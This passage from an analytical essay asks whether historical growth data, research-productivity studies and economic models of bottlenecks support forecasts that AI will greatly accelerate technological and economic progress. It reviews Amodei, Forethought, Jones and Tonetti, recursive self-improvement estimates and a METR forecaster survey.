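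The early data are also a serious weakness. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, let alone its output, and historians' estimates for many regions are little more than guesses. Hanson used an output series by the economist Brad DeLong, who had estimated early incomes from population growth using a relationship like Kremer's, so the series can't provide much independent support for Kremer's model. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed this literature in 2020, doubted that the data could distinguish a long, smooth acceleration from slow growth followed by one big change at the Industrial Revolution. The distinction matters because only the smooth acceleration implies that growth should still be accelerating.

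Growth sped up a great deal between 1700 and 1960, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on ancient data. It is much less certain whether this acceleration was part of a general law.

### More researchers for the same progress

All these feedback models need ideas to remain reasonably easy to find. The main evidence that they do not comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They split progress into two parts:

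growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip grew at a roughly constant 35% a year, in line with Moore's law. But the research effort behind that growth was 18 times larger in 2014 than in the early 1970s, so each unit of effort achieved an eighteenth as much. Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity also fell in medicine and in work on crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, which together imply a growth rate about 56% of its earlier level.

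A steady trend may depend on growing investment as well as on the technology itself. The semiconductor industry had to spend more and more to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. With a constant number of engineers, Moore's law would probably have slowed long ago.

The figure for the whole economy relies on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Alexey Guzey and others argue that this is a poor measure of innovation. Official statistics have missed large improvements. Nordhaus, for example, showed in the 1990s that price indices had overlooked most of the fall in the cost of light. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the results for chips and crops, which use physical measures.

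A more basic objection is that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors from 2,300 added 2,300, while the latest doubling added tens of billions. Counted in transistors, each researcher now achieves far more than in 1971. Both ways of counting are valid, but acceleration here means a rising percentage rate, as it does in Kurzweil's and Lienhard's laws, so Bloom's measure is the right one for this question.

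Old fields may also run out of ideas while new ones emerge. Someone who studied only steam engines after 1850 would have concluded that ideas were running out, just as electricity was arriving. The figures for the whole economy are meant to account for this by including new industries. They still show a decline, but they are the most exposed to the criticism of total factor productivity.

Technological progress can accelerate even as research productivity falls, if research effort grows faster than productivity declines. That may be much of what happened after the 1830s, when, in Lienhard's account, society began to train engineers and build laboratories on a large scale. But Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity in the American economy fell by about 5% a year. At that rate, research effort has to double every 14 years to keep growth steady, and grow faster still for growth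 to accelerate. American research effort grew by about 4% a year, partly because a rising share of workers moved into research, which cannot continue indefinitely.

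## Whether the historical record supports forecasts for AI

The argument that FohBoh.ai and similar writers make from history has three steps:

1. New technologies have repeatedly made important tasks much faster.
2. AI is another technology of the same kind.
3. AI will therefore bring speed-ups as large as the earlier ones, or larger.

The first step is true of the famous cases, though the gain was usually less than tenfold and many of the tasks then stopped getting much faster. In 1970 a forecaster could have pointed out that steamers, piston airliners and jets had each cut the time of an Atlantic crossing by more than half, and predicted that the next technology would do the same. Concorde did, but it was retired in 2003 and nothing as fast has replaced it.

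The second step has a problem whether or not AI resembles earlier technologies. If AI is like steam or the assembly line, we should expect it to make many tasks several times faster, speed up whole jobs by less, and raise the economy's productivity only gradually. That would still make it a major technology, but wouldn't support a forecast that its gains will exceed all earlier ones by orders of magnitude. If AI is different enough to do far better than earlier technologies, their record is poor evidence of how much better. The claim that the gains will be larger therefore needs a separate argument, based on something AI does that earlier machines did not.

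The best-known forecasts do offer such an argument, but they concern the pace of progress, while most of the historical cases concern the time a task takes. A train three times as fast as a coach doesn't make engineers invent things three times as fast. The closest precedent is probably calculation, which sped up by about 2% a year in the early twentieth century and by 55 to 60% a year in the 1950s and 1960s. That is a more than twentyfold increase in the rate of progress, but only in one narrow field.

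### A century of progress in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a future AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He predicts that such AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024).

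He bases his tenfold figure on the history of discovery in biology, not on railways or computers. He estimates that major discoveries such as CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines, made about once a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His main evidence is that a tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used for general gene editing.

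This is suggestive, but all his examples are successes. We know someone could have found CRISPR's use earlier because someone eventually found it. Nobody has a list of the promising ideas that equally clever people pursued without result.

The effect on biology as a whole also depends on how the major discoveries combine with other work. Suppose they supply half of all progress and become ten times as frequent. If the other half continues alongside them at its old pace, total progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times as fast. But if every advance needs a discovery followed by what was an equally long period of work that does not speed up, such as clinical trials, Amdahl's law puts total progress at 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times as fast. Amodei reaches a tenfold speedup by assuming that nearly everything else in biology follows from the major discoveries.

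He does take bottlenecks seriously. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He cites supersonic flight as one technology that regulation or misplaced fear held back. He expects these limits to constrain AI most at first and less as it finds ways around them, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

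In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less, across many fields. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI can do what human researchers do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

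Research by Bloom and his co-authors can be used to estimate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. American research effort grew by about 4% a year, which would make it 50 times as large after a century. To make the same progress in a decade, effort would have to go through that fiftyfold growth in ten years and also be ten times as large at every stage, so it would end up about 500 times its present size. This assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, which is optimistic. If AI's cognitive work grew twentyfold each year, it would pass that level little more than two years after it matched the work of all human researchers.

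The case therefore does use past rates as a guide to how much research is needed for progress and how fast AI has been improving, but it depends mainly on AI doing the research. Computers already solve researchers' equations, and DNA sequencing machines have changed biology, but people still choose the problems, plan the experiments and interpret the results. Amdahl's law limits how much a machine can speed up research by taking over one step, but that limit would not apply to a machine that took over all of them. I think this would be a real difference from steam engines, but it is still largely a forecast.

 

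Even a huge supply of cognitive work would not be enough to speed up research that is limited by something other than thinking. For example, adding theorists to a field would not produce the results of a ten-year trial any sooner.

### When AI speeds up its own development

A feedback effect should appear first in AI research, which needs little besides researchers, computers and data. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement in some way. The strength of the feedback matters because each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the percentage rate of improvement keeps rising without more researchers or computing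 power.

In a simple version of their model, that happens when

a × b × c > 1

The three terms are:

- **a, the return to research.** This is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been roughly tripling each year, so a is about 1.
- **b, AI's contribution to research.** This is how much research effort rises when AI becomes one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark results.
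- **c, the effect of better algorithms.** Each time algorithms become e (about 2.7) times as efficient, AI gains roughly 6.5 points on the index.

With these values, b has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself at Anthropic if switching to the newer model raised research productivity by that much.

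The actual gain seems to be less than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

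The conclusion is fragile. The fourfold estimate was for Mythos Preview, but the points were counted using a different model. More importantly, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still tripled, a would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Other uncertainties would strengthen the conclusion. The fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and it applies only to people's own work, which is just part of what research needs. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

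A loop below the threshold can still speed up research, so the result is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before. But the acceleration would fade unless companies kept adding people and computers.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. If a task requires two algorithms and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the computation the other needs soon limits the total improvement. Code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. AI might also improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, such as optimising programs and proving theorems, but much more slowly at other work. Not all the obstacles are technical. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

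### Why earlier technologies took decades to pay off

Faster AI research would change the wider economy only as people used its results, and earlier technologies took a long time to spread. The standard example is electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David noted that Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920.

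The delay had practical causes. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines, which had to stand along the shafts, often on several floors. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work needed. But an owner whose steam-powered factory still worked well had little reason to rebuild it until it wore out. Productivity growth in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

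David was responding to a puzzle about computers known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth had slowed since the early 1970s, although the cost of computing was halving about every two years. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, as David's account suggested it might, but the boom lasted only about ten years. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) argues that this disappointment deserves as much attention as the slow success of electricity. He says the same of the boom after the Second World War, which in his view was not driven by radical new technologies. A delay before the gains arrive therefore does not guarantee that large and lasting gains will follow.

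Nicholas Crafts compared steam, electricity and computing by estimating how much each added to annual growth in output per worker. Steam's contribution in Britain peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, some eight decades after James Watt patented his improved engine. Electricity added around one point a year in the United States in the 1920s. Computing and communications equipment added more than half a point a year even when Robert Solow saw no sign of computers in the productivity statistics, and about 1.5 points or more in the late 1990s.

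Crafts concluded that computers had raised productivity sooner and by more than steam had, and that the productivity paradox arose largely because people had expected too much. His estimates give some support to both sides of the argument about AI. The later technologies contributed more, but three technologies in two countries are too few to establish a trend. Even the largest contribution added less than two percentage points to annual productivity growth at its peak.

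Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a similar course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the whole process to take decades. Their "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so the word does not mean minor. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, people will adopt AI only as fast as they can establish that it is safe.

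They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults reported using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The tools have improved greatly since then, but more recent evidence also shows little effect on most businesses. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and others, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected, on average, that it would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They may not notice small gains, but they would presumably notice a tenfold increase.

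### How slow tasks limit output

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), explain how automation could continue for 200 years without making growth explode. When machines make something much cheaper, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it. The tasks that machines do badly then account for more of the economy and limit overall growth. Farming, for instance, has become far more productive, but its share of output has shrunk towards zero.

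In one version of their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even when very few tasks are left for them. American growth has also been steady, at about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones in *AI and Our Economic Future*. He adds that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but that its user is not 100 million times as productive.

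Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show how strong this effect could be. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of economic output, and machines become infinitely productive at all of them while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely might account for a third of output. With the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for σ, infinitely productive AI would raise output by a factor of 1.5^0.43, or about 19%. (They give 18%.)

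If σ is 0.5, output rises by 50%, the maximum that Amdahl's law allows when a machine speeds up a third of a job. If σ is 0.75, output more than triples, and if σ is 1 or above, output becomes infinite. The forecast therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure for an economy that doesn't yet exist. In the example, everyone who used to do the cognitive work also stays idle. Output would rise more if they moved to the remaining tasks.

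Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, in a model where automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must break down before then.

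Their study of the past helps explain why a famous speed-up may do little for the economy as a whole. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines for tasks already automated, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Speeding up an automated task brings diminishing benefits, and most of the gain comes from automating more tasks.

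The historical data are weak, however. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to research lists of tasks and estimate when machines took over each one. In their main results, machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

The forecasts also changed from draft to draft. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a version in which a growth explosion might not become detectable until after 2100. In Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written four months later, the fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040. The economists call their numbers preliminary, and the mechanism is more convincing than any of the dates.

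### Whether AI could remove its own bottlenecks

People who expect faster change generally accept that slow tasks limit growth, but doubt that those tasks will stay slow. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. In an earlier essay, Dominic Coey (2025) argues instead that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if a few slow sectors kept total growth modest.

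Software can also spread much faster than electric motors did. A company can give its staff a new AI model within a day, without replacing buildings or wiring. This removes one of the main causes of delay in David's account, but companies still need to reorganise work. The developers on GitHub who adopted AI wrote many times as much code, yet published only 30% more releases.

AI can also work on the step that is holding it back. At the software company where human review became the bottleneck, AI took on much of the reviewing. A steam engine could not fix slow coal loading or a poor factory layout. This difference is probably the best reason to expect a shorter delay than in the past, though one company's experience with code is weak evidence about clinical trials or construction.

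Physical work is the hardest case for this reply. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might speed it up, first by directing human workers and then by running factories in which robots build more robots. The paper suggests that directing workers better could raise physical output about tenfold. This estimate combines the productivity gaps between average and top workers and between average and top firms, then adds the effect of people moving from office jobs to manual ones.

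That seems far too generous, because wages and output differ between workers and firms for many reasons that instructions through an earpiece would not remove, including equipment and experience. When Ford's foreman reorganised the piston bench without changing the tools, output per worker rose by a factor of 2.2. The labour needed to build a whole Model T fell by a factor of only 3 in ten years, even with a great deal of new machinery.

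For robots, Forethought compares the value of what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. This suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years, and Forethought thinks that round-the-clock operation and better management could cut this to about one. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. The estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on, so the true time could be much longer. Forethought expects physical production to accelerate later and more slowly than software, because new factories take longer to build than new AI systems take to train.

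Economic models don't settle whether the bottlenecks will keep limiting growth. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, one recent model allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth cannot accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the slow tasks, so the large gains come late. These positions are compatible, but forecasts differ because people disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last and hardest tasks.

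AI's ability to improve itself does not settle the question either, because its likely effect is disputed. In a footnote quoted in LessWrong's discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says that AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. A commenter objected that he seems to assume AI will remain only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, without explaining why it would stop there.

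### Where forecasters disagree

A small 2025 survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute helps show where the disagreement lies. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports the views of 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, with some two-year period before 2029 bringing as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

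| Question | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agree about acceleration when they assume that AI can do month-long research projects better than people. Good results on day-long tasks would not have changed their minds much, since many already expected such results. This suggests that these forecasters consider long, open-ended projects a better test of whether AI can speed up research.

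The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about how likely extreme events outside AI research were, such as a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything a person can, and expected energy use to change enormously as a result. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and many doubted that even very capable AI would quickly overcome physical limits and human intervention.

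With only 18 participants, whose answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have come out differently. METR also says that the experts do not represent the field as a whole. But the gap over extreme events is too wide for a few changed answers to remove. It concerns the same issue that divides the economists, which is how quickly faster research can change the physical world.
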